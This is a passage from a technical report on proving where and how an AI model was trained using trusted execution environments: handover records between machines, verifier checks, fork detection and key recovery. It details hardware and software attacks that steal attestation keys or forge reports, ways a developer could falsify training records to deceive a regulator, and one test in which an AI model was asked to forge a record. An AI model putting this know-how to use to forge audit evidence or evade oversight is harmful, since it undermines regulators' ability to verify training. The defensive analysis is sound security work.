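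| Create a new key that the old one endorses | A chain of keys, each endorsed by the one before | Someone else has to endorse the next key | The thief can sign for one segment and endorse a false successor |
| Derive the key again from a service | One public key and a report from each machine | The next machine gets the key from the service | The thief can sign for the whole run, or for every application if the service's root key leaks |
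| Leave signing to an outside service | The service's signatures and its log of requests | The key is safe in the service | A thief who takes the service's key can sign for every run that uses it |
| Keep no long-lived secrets in the TEE | Hardware-signed records with matching hashes | There is no key to recover | The TEE has no signing key to steal, but a stolen hardware attestation key allows forgery |

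*Mage* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) describes how one SGX enclave can pass a secret to another on the same computer. The two enclaves attest each other and agree on a key to encrypt the secret. The receiver can then confirm receipt so that the sender can delete its copy. A and B could transfer a signing key the same way using remote attestation, but the verifier would have to trust A's software to delete its copy.

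**Endorsing a new key.** Segment B generates its own key, and segment A signs a statement naming that key as the successor to its own. A thief who steals one segment's key can't use it to sign as the other. However, A has to be running when B is ready.

A key service like the one Zhou and colleagues describe for dstack can derive the same signing key for B as for A, so restarting after a crash is easy. But if the service replaces its root key after a suspected leak, the job's signing key changes too, and the verifier again needs an endorsement linking the old key to the new one.

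**Signing outside the TEE.** The job could send each checkpoint hash with a fresh attestation report to a service, which would check the report and sign the hash. The service could also refuse requests from a second machine. An attacker inside the training VM could request signatures on false hashes, but only until the company noticed and withdrew the VM's permission. If the service were unavailable, the job could keep training but would have to wait for signatures.

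**Keeping no secrets.** Guo and colleagues designed an "exclave", an execution environment that protects code and data from changes but doesn't depend on hiding anything from the machine's operator. They built it for federated learning, in which several data owners train one model without pooling their data. After each task, the exclave hashes its inputs and outputs, and the hardware signs these hashes together with a measurement of the code:

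record = (input hashes, code measurement, output hashes)

An auditor links two records when an output hash in one equals an input hash in the other. If the fine-tuning job used this method, A's last record would list the checkpoint's hash as an output and B's first record would list the same hash as an input, so no key would have to survive the restart.

This design needs firmware that AMD doesn't offer. An SEV-SNP VM keeps its communication key in its own memory, and anyone who stole it could request false reports. Guo and colleagues would replace the key with a memory page that only the VM and the security processor can access. Since they couldn't change AMD's firmware, their prototype signs with a virtual TPM that runs in the same VM at a higher privilege level. The TPM's signing key is still in the main processor's memory, where an attacker might extract it through side effects such as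 cache use.

Even with the new firmware, an exclave record would prove only that the computation happened at least once. Two machines could each continue from the same checkpoint and produce valid records. Guo and colleagues say that withheld records cause visible inconsistencies. This is true when a later record depends on a missing one, but an operator who withholds a whole branch leaves no gap in the other.

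For the fine-tuning job, a new key on each machine seems the best choice with current hardware. It limits what a thief can sign. The endorsement can also include the checkpoint hash, so the verifier can link the data as well as the keys.

### The handover record

The procedure below is an illustration built from published parts, not a tested protocol. When segment i ends, its TEE signs a handover record:

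record i = (run identifier, i, checkpoint hash, next public key, hash of next attestation report)

handover i = record i, signed with the private key of segment i

Each field prevents a particular problem:

| Field | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | The operator could attach a segment from another run that used the same software |
| Segment number | A verifier could miss two endorsements for the same position |
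| Checkpoint hash | The successor could start from an older or altered checkpoint |
| Next public key | Any machine could claim to be the successor |
| Hash of the next attestation report | The operator could later show a different report from the one that A checked |

The run identifier can be the hash of an opening record that the company signs before training. This record would contain hashes of the base model, dataset and settings, along with the public keys of anyone allowed to approve software or endorse a successor after a crash. Liu and Sharma's chain begins with a similar record, signed by a permanent root key, that includes a nonce, the first public key, and hashes of the initial state and training function.

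Their later records come close to a handover record:

record = (contents, hash of previous record, next public key, signature)

Each private key signs one record and then expires. The software derives the next private key by hashing the current one, so a thief can't work backwards to earlier keys but can compute all the later ones. If machine B derived its key from machine A's in this way, anyone who stole A's key could also sign as B, so B should generate its key from fresh randomness.

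A planned handover from A to B would then work like this:

1. A saves its last checkpoint, signs its hash and stops training.
2. B creates a signing key and requests an attestation report that covers the key, the run identifier, the segment number and a nonce from A.
3. A checks the report, signs the handover record, adds it to a public log and deletes its private key.
4. B obtains the checkpoint key and loads the checkpoint. If its hash matches the one in the handover record, B signs a start record that contains the hashes of both.

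The start record is necessary because A's signature shows only which checkpoint B was supposed to use. B's signature on the start record shows that approved software loaded that checkpoint, provided the software signs only after checking the hash. The job can use the same record to claim the checkpoint in its ledger.

Hashing a large checkpoint takes longer than signing it. Guo and colleagues needed 687 milliseconds to hash 1 GB and 4 milliseconds to create and sign a report with the virtual TPM. At that speed, hashing the 570 GB checkpoint of a 41-billion-parameter model would take about six and a half minutes in one stream. With eight parallel streams, it would take about 49 seconds, and the job would then sign a short list of the eight hashes.

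### The verifier's algorithm

The verifier starts with the opening record, the attestation reports, the log and the final model, and knows the company's public key. The check has seven steps:

1. Verify the company's signature on the opening record and compute the run identifier. Confirm that segment 1 started from the stated base model.
2. For each segment, verify the attestation report back to the hardware manufacturer. Check the measurement, security versions and debug setting against the approved policy, and confirm that the report covers this segment's public key, run identifier and number.
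3. Verify the segment's checkpoint signatures and confirm that the checkpoint numbers rise without gaps.
4. Verify the handover record under the segment's key. Compare its checkpoint hash with the last one the segment signed, and its report hash with the successor's actual report.
5. Verify the successor's start record and confirm that it contains the same checkpoint hash.
6. Search the log for any other handover or start record with the same run identifier and segment number. Reject the run if one exists without an authorised explanation.
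7. Hash the final model and compare the result with the last signed record.

As in key release, step 2 should include the GPU's report as well as the VM's.

The check is fast and needs no GPU. Guo and colleagues generated artificial records for federated training and timed an auditor on a VM with four virtual processors. Checking the signatures and linking the records took 0.2 seconds for 10 clients over 100 rounds and 19 seconds for 100 clients over 1,000 rounds. The larger set of records took up 162 MB. These times exclude checking each signing key's endorsement, which a verifier would have to do once per segment here.

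### Three segments, one planned stop and one crash

Suppose the job saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. After three days, machine A has saved 144 checkpoints and hands over to machine B as planned. B reaches checkpoint 200 after another 28 hours and crashes 20 minutes later. The job resumes on machine C.

B can't endorse C, because B's private key existed only in the memory that the crash erased. The company therefore needs a witness. The key-release service could fill this role, since it has to check C's attestation report anyway. The company puts the witness's public key in the opening record, so the verifier knows before any crash which witness may supply a missing endorsement.

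The witness waits until B's lease has ended. It then reads the newest ledger entry, checks B's signature on checkpoint 200, and verifies C's report. If everything matches, it signs a handover record with the usual fields and a note that B did not take part.

| Log entry | Segment | Checkpoint | Endorsed key | Signed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening record | 1 | Base model | A's key | Company's key |
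| Start record | 1 | Base model | None | A's key |
| Planned handover | 1 | 144 | B's key | A's key |
| Start record | 2 | 144 | None | B's key |
| Crash handover | 2 | 200 | C's key | Witness's key |
| Start record | 3 | 200 | None | C's key |

The log also contains each signed checkpoint hash. In this example, A's VM must start before the company signs the opening record, so that the company can check A's report and include A's key in it.

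The planned handover is stronger evidence than the crash handover because, to accept C, the verifier has to trust the witness as well as the TEEs. A dishonest witness could declare a crash that never happened and name a successor while B was still working, but it couldn't forge B's signature on a different checkpoint or remove the checkpoints B had already logged. Running the witness inside a TEE would let the verifier check its software too.

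The 20 minutes of training after checkpoint 200 don't appear in the log. C repeats those steps, and the verifier cannot find out what B's version contained.

### How two endorsements reveal a fork

Suppose A endorses B and also endorses a machine D, both from checkpoint 144. A verifier who receives only the records for A and B sees a complete chain, and so does another verifier who receives only the records for A and D.

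If both endorsements are in the log, the conflict is easy to find:

handover 1 = (run 7, segment 1, checkpoint 144, B's key, B's report), signed by A

handover 1′ = (run 7, segment 1, checkpoint 144, D's key, D's report), signed by A

The verifier knows that someone used A's private key to endorse two successors, because nobody could have signed both endorsements without it. Approved software should never endorse two, so the software had a flaw, the host restored or copied A's state, or somebody stole the key. The verifier can't tell which of these happened.

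A similar but innocent case can arise if B crashes after A endorses it but before B starts training, and A then endorses D as a replacement. The second record should state that it replaces the first, and the verifier should accept it only if B never signed a start record.

A verifier should reject any handover that isn't in the log. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) store training records in an append-only Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose root changes if anyone alters an entry. They built it by extending Rekor, an existing log for software signatures. But they assume that the log's operator is honest. A dishonest operator could show one verifier the endorsement of B and another the endorsement of D. The verifiers could detect this by comparing the root hashes they received for the same log size.

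The job's ledger can also reject A's second endorsement when A submits it. D's software should then refuse to start without a logged endorsement. An attacker can run modified software on D that skips this check, but D's report will show the wrong measurement.

### When the successor runs a different image

So far, A could verify B by comparing B's measurement with its own. That fails if the company has fixed a bug between the two segments, because the fix changes the measurement. A then needs a way to determine which other measurement to accept, and B has to verify that A was a genuine predecessor before accepting A's checkpoint.

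Images A and B cannot each contain the other's measurement. Adding B's measurement to A's image changes A's measurement, and adding that new value to B's image changes B's measurement, so the two developers could never finish updating them.

Chen and Zhang found a way around this for SGX. The processor computes a measurement by hashing an enclave's pages in order, so someone who knows the intermediate hash at one point can continue from there. Their system, Mage, uses this as follows:

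1. The developers finish both enclaves except for a last block of data.
2. They compute the intermediate hash of each enclave up to that block.
3. They put the same list of intermediate hashes in the last block of both enclaves.
4. When A needs B's measurement, it takes B's intermediate hash from the list and continues the calculation over the last block. A can read the block's contents from its own memory because both copies are identical.

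In simplified form, where ‖ again means joining two values:

B's measurement = hash(B's intermediate hash ‖ shared last block)

The method also works for larger groups, since a single 4 KB page can hold the entries for 85 enclaves. Computing one measurement took about 21.7 microseconds on a laptop. With one such page, Mage added 62 KB to an enclave's memory. Chen and Zhang say the method can be extended to AMD's confidential VMs and other TEEs that measure software by hashing it, but they built it only for SGX.

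Mage would suit a run whose images the company has prepared in advance, such as one for training and another for the final evaluation. It doesn't help with a bug the company finds on the second day. Changing one image changes its intermediate hash, so the company would have to rebuild the whole group, and A is already running with the old list. Chen and Zhang left out updates on purpose because they think people should inspect a new version before other enclaves trust it.

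For later fixes, the company can use a signed policy. Every image contains the company's policy key, and the policy lists the approved measurements:

policy = (run identifier, policy version, approved measurements), signed by the company

When B starts with a corrected image, A checks B's report against the newest policy, and B checks A's report in the same way. These checks confirm to each side that the company approved the other's software. Apache Teaclave, an open-source computing platform that Chen and Zhang discuss, has a similar arrangement in which outside auditors inspect and sign each enclave, and every enclave contains the auditors' public keys.

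As in key release, listing exact measurements keeps out old, vulnerable images from the same developer. The company should also log each policy version, so the host can't give A an outdated policy that still permits a vulnerable image.

The signature shows that the company approved the change, but not that the change was harmless. A corrected data loader may have little effect on the model, while a new loss function could change what it learns. To tell such changes apart, a verifier needs the source code of both images and a way to reproduce their measurements.

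### What existing systems attest

Several systems produce signed evidence about training. They cover different parts of the claim, and none seems designed primarily for moving a job between machines.

Spoczynski and colleagues designed Atlas to track a model from its data through training to deployment. Software running beside the training job hashes its input and output files and signs the hashes with a key generated in the TEE. Each new record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs. If A's checkpoint were an input to B's work, this would link the two segments even if their signing keys differed. But the published design has no rule limiting each checkpoint to one successor, and Spoczynski and colleagues leave training across several TEEs to future work.

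*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen et al., 2024) attests a complete training job in one SGX enclave. The enclave reads the dataset and settings, trains the model, and puts a hash of the results in its attestation report. Other enclaves can attest the model's accuracy or fairness, and a verifier uses the model's hash to combine the statements. The training enclave needs no workload signing key. However, it produces its proof of training only at the end, so a crash halfway through would leave no signed evidence of the completed part. The company could treat each segment as a separate job that takes one checkpoint as input and produces another as output.

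Training Witnesses gives the most detailed record. For every update, Liu and Sharma's software records a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after. It also repeats a random sample of the updates, 1% in their main tests, and compares the results. If a trainer falsifies only the optimizer state in k updates, the chance that the repeats miss all of them is at most 0.99ᵏ, or about 37% for 100 updates and 0.7% for 500.

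The software that signs these records doesn't run in a TEE. Liu and Sharma hide its keys in obscured code, a technique called white-box cryptography, and assume the trainer can't extract or imitate it. As a small test, they asked the AI model Kimi K3 to forge a valid record, and it failed after eight hours. They don't claim this shows the method is secure. Their formal proofs allow for a stronger alternative, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly.

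| System | What a signed record links | Training tests | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoczynski and colleagues | Input files, output files and the TEE's software | Fine-tuning of BERT and a BGE reranker, both language models | Less than 8% more training time |
| Duddu and colleagues | Dataset, settings, model design and trained model | Six models with about 12,000 to 14.7 million parameters | Depends mainly on the size of the files to hash |
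| Guo and colleagues | Inputs, code and outputs of each task | Six models with up to 124 million parameters, usually with four clients | Less than 12% lower throughput |
| Liu and Sharma | Data and model state for each update | Language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more GPU memory |

Atlas, ExclaveFL and Training Witnesses report no restart tests, and Duddu and colleagues ran each job in their reported experiments without a planned interruption. These results don't show how often a real handover would fail or how long it would take.

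Training Witnesses would even reject the fine-tuning job after its crash, because its verifier allows one attempt per nonce and treats an aborted run as a failure. Without this rule, a dishonest trainer could abort whenever the software selected a false update to repeat, and try again until the random checks missed every false update.

Allowing restarts would bring that attack back, because an operator can cause a crash at any moment. The job could record its choice of updates to repeat before revealing it to the operator, and the witness could require the next machine to finish any outstanding check. The log should also record every crash. A run that stopped twice for host maintenance is less suspicious than one that stopped 40 times, each time just after the software had selected an update to repeat.

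### Work that leaves no record

A complete chain of keys doesn't rule out other work between segments. Suppose ten hours pass between A's last signature and B's start record. During that time, an operator with access to the checkpoint key could copy checkpoint 144 to another machine and train it on data the company never declared. The operator can't put the result back into the official run, because its hash would differ from the one A signed. But the unofficial model would still exist, and the verifier would see only a ten-hour gap.

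Unrecorded work can also influence the official run without changing the checkpoint. For example, the operator could run clones from checkpoint 144 with different random seeds, then start B from the genuine checkpoint with the seed that performed best. Every signature and hash would still be correct.

The company can prevent this trick by fixing the seed, data order and later settings in the opening record. It can't fix decisions in advance if they depend on how training goes, such as lowering the learning rate after a sudden rise in the loss. For those, the verifier can see when the company made the change and who approved it, but not how many alternatives someone tried first.

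## What happens to the record if one machine's keys are stolen?

A verifier's checks rely on private keys staying inside the hardware. In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from fully patched Intel servers with less than $1,000 of equipment, so a verifier needs to know how much of a record it can still trust after a theft.

In the three-segment run, machine A handed over to B at checkpoint 144, then B crashed after checkpoint 200 and C took over. Each segment has its own workload signing key, and each checkpoint has its own data key, protected by a master key.

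### Three different losses

| Key stolen from B | What the thief can read | What the thief can forge |
|---|---|---|
| Data key for checkpoint 200 | That checkpoint | Nothing in the signed record |
| Master key, if the service exports it | Every checkpoint it protects, from all three segments | Nothing in the signed record |
| Workload signing key | Nothing | Entries for segment 2 and the endorsement of a false successor |
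| Hardware attestation key | Whatever the key-release service sends to an approved machine | Reports that describe any software as running on B |

Checkpoint 200 is a single file containing everything the model learned on A and B. The thief could alter the weights and encrypt them again, but their hash would no longer match the one B signed, so C would not load them.

The damage from stealing machine B's signing key depends on when the theft happens. Once B's successor, C, has started, a false checkpoint 200 conflicts with entries already in the log. While B is still running, the thief can log a false checkpoint 201 before B logs the real one. The ledger then rejects B's entry, and B stops. Because the false checkpoint carries a valid signature from B, the witness may endorse C to continue from it. C's own signatures would be valid, but C would be continuing from a model that B didn't train.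 A's segment is unaffected because A used a different key.

A thief with a hardware attestation key can forge a report for a TEE that doesn't exist. The key-release service may then send the thief the checkpoint keys, and the witness may endorse the fake TEE as the next segment. The stolen key can come from any machine that the policy accepts, even one that never worked on the run. The thief can't replace B's original report, though, because A's handover record contains its hash.

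### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Four of the recent attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* covers the first, WireTap, and The Hacker News (2025) and KU Leuven describe Battering RAM. Chuang, Seto and colleagues summarise their attack, TEE.fail, in *Poster*. *DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), describes the newest.

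| Attack | Affected systems | What the researchers obtained | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | SGX with DDR4 memory | An SGX attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD VM | Under $1,000 |
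| DDRop (September 2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | On TDX, a victim VM's memory and reports with a false measurement | $159 |

TEE.fail caused all three kinds of loss. On Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues took the platform key that certifies attestation keys, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report. On AMD's newest server chips, they took signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library that a training job might well use. On the Secret Network, they extracted one node's private key, which was enough to obtain the master key shared by all the validators.

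The attackers presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads with no TEE protection.

DDRop makes a genuine TDX machine sign a false measurement, so the attacker doesn't need to steal the attestation key. Installing the board takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. A stronger TDX memory-integrity mode protects other customers' VMs from the attack but doesn't stop an attacker from forging the measurement of their own VM.

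Intel and AMD do not plan to fix TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. The attack works because the processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't change this on current processors.

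Some attacks of 2026 used only software, so guarding the server room would not have stopped them. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root attestation seed from AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, known as Milan. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not released. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a previously disclosed vulnerability. *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on SEV-SNP that lets an attacker forge reports, and *SKYFALL* describes one that lets privileged software extract data from confidential VMs.

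### When the party being checked owns the machines

In the fine-tuning example, the company rents its machines from a cloud provider, which has little reason to help the company deceive a regulator. A provider caught opening customers' servers would probably lose far more business than it could gain.

This reasoning fails if an AI developer trains in its own data centre and has to prove to a regulator what it trained. The developer then has a motive to falsify the record and unlimited time alone with the hardware. It could extract one attestation key, train an undeclared model on unprotected machines, and sign a complete and consistent record of a different run. The vendors' threat model assumes that the operator provides physical security, but in this case the operator is the potential attacker.

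A key can also be stolen before the machines arrive. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's forum, Elod points out that someone could extract a key from a second-hand processor and use it months or years later. Cameras installed on the first day of training would not detect the theft.

### How recovery works

When Intel fixes a serious flaw in the trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware and firmware that a TEE relies on, it can begin a "TCB recovery". It raises the security version of the fixed component and publishes signed reference data listing the current versions. A verifier compares a report with this data and gets a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate".

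The recovery that began on 10 February 2026 covers the TDX flaws that Google's team found, including the one that let a host take over a migratable VM. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, verifiers that request the "early" edition of the reference data have received the new data since that day. Those that request the "standard" edition, or don't specify one, will receive it on 10 February 2027. Until then, a verifier that uses the default can accept a machine with a known, serious flaw as up to date.

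Intel describes the delay as a grace period, because an immediate change could lock out a large share of users whose machines still lacked the update. A company training on valuable data has less reason to wait. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported on the day of disclosure that its servers already had the fixes, so requesting the early edition should not have excluded those servers.

The provider has to install a new TDX module. Some hypervisors can do this while VMs are running, but others require a restart, which ends the training segment. A new module doesn't restore secrecy to keys that somebody has already taken from a VM. If the company suspects a theft from B, it also has to:

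1. Raise the minimum version in its key-release policy and use the early reference data.
2. Log a dated revocation of B's signing key and stop accepting reports from B's chip.
3. Start the next segment on a patched machine, with a new report and a new signing key. The witness has to endorse this key, because the thief could also sign an endorsement with B's key.
4. Encrypt the newest checkpoint under a new data key, and replace the master key if B ever held it.

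Re-encrypting the older checkpoints is often not worth the effort, because the provider stores the files and could have kept the old versions. For a 41-billion-parameter model, 200 checkpoints of 570 GB come to 114 TB, which would take about ten hours to transfer in each direction at 25 Gbit/s.

Recovering from a stolen hardware key is harder. Intel's platform key depends on the machine's security version, so some updates can replace it (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025, *Proof of Cloud*). But the February recovery updates only the TDX module, so a thief who still holds a valid platform key could apparently write the new module version into a forged report. TEE.fail also worked on machines with "UpToDate" status, so an attacker with physical access could steal the replacement key too. Elod asked Intel how to restore trust in such a machine, but the thread contains no reply.

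AMD's chip key changes with the firmware version, so raising the minimum version stops a thief who holds only an older version's secret. It doesn't stop a thief who has a Milan chip's root seed, so the safest policy is to reject all reports from Milan processors.

### What about segments signed before the flaw was known?

Suppose B signed its checkpoints on a machine with an affected TDX module, which Intel (2026) lists as versions up to 1.5.20 or 2.0.12, depending on the processor. The flaw existed before it was announced, so a valid report from that time doesn't prove that nobody had exploited it.

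Someone who steals B's key in March can sign a record and date it January, but can't add it to the part of the log that existed in January. The verifier should ignore dates inside signed records and use the date when each record entered the log. This works only if somebody other than the operator has kept the log's earlier root hashes. An early log date shows only that the record existed by then, so the record could still be false.

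The date of public disclosure isn't the right cut-off for the takeover flaw. Intel's customers began receiving the fixes in September 2025, so some providers could have learned of the flaw months earlier. For a migratable VM, a verifier could weigh the evidence this way:

| When the record entered the log | Who could have known of the flaw | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Before Google's 2025 review | Anyone who had found it independently | Good evidence, but not proof |
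| From the review to 10 February 2026, affected module | Google, Intel and, from September, customers who received the fixes | Weaker evidence, especially if the provider was one of them |
| After 10 February 2026, affected module | Everyone | Reject |
| After 10 February 2026, fixed module | Everyone, but the fix blocks the attack | Accept, as far as this flaw is concerned |

Doubts about segment 2 also affect the final model, because C continued from B's last checkpoint. The company could repeat segment 2 from checkpoint 144 on a patched machine and compare the results. That would take about 28 hours, and the comparison would have to allow for small differences in GPU arithmetic. A match would be much stronger evidence than another signature on the old record.

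The interposer attacks have no such cut-off, because no patch ends the period of risk, so a segment's credibility depends on who could have had physical access to the machine before and during the run.

### Limiting the damage in advance

A new signing key for each segment limits what a thief can sign, but it gives no protection if the thief has a hardware attestation key.

Erasing old keys protects against later break-ins. If A deletes its signing key after the handover, someone who attacks A a month later can't sign as segment 1. But the verifier has to trust that A deleted the key, and a thief may have taken it before then. DDRop, which silently discards writes to memory, might also be able to discard the write that erases a key, although nobody has reported testing this. If checkpoint keys are erased too, an auditor can't decrypt a checkpoint to repeat a segment from it.

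Splitting the master key among several holders, as dstack can do, would have prevented a loss like the Secret Network's, where breaking into one node was enough. But the complete data key still has to be in the training VM's memory when the job opens a checkpoint. And if every holder relies on the same attestation check, a forged report that passes it can get all the shares released. At least one holder should therefore check something else, such as whether the company has scheduled a restart.

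Knowing a machine's location can provide that second check. Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance, which uses a TDX report and a signed statement from the machine's TPM, whose key the cloud provider has certified. The verifier checks that the two contain matching measurements, so an attacker can't combine a report from a machine at home with a TPM statement from a data centre. They built it on Google Cloud servers with TDX. SEV-SNP currently lacks the run-time measurements the design needs.

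*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler method in which the organisation that manages the machines signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. Checking the certificate adds about 5 milliseconds, and the organisation can revoke it without waiting for Intel or AMD. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes it as a signed statement of who owns a machine.

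All three methods leave the verifier dependent on whoever issues the certificates. This may be acceptable for a rented machine, although a dishonest technician or a government order could still give someone access. In a developer's own data centre, the developer under inspection would issue the certificates.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai also describes, comes closer to what a regulator would need. Several independent organisations keep a shared register of processors and their locations, and a majority must approve each addition. Members can inspect a machine in person and attach tamper-evident radio tags. But if somebody stole the machine's attestation key before the inspection, forged reports would still carry the registered identifier. Sakurai suggests resetting the platform's stored secrets at deployment, for which Intel offers SGX Factory Reset. This kind of reset would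 not help on a Milan processor, because its root seed is in permanent fuses.
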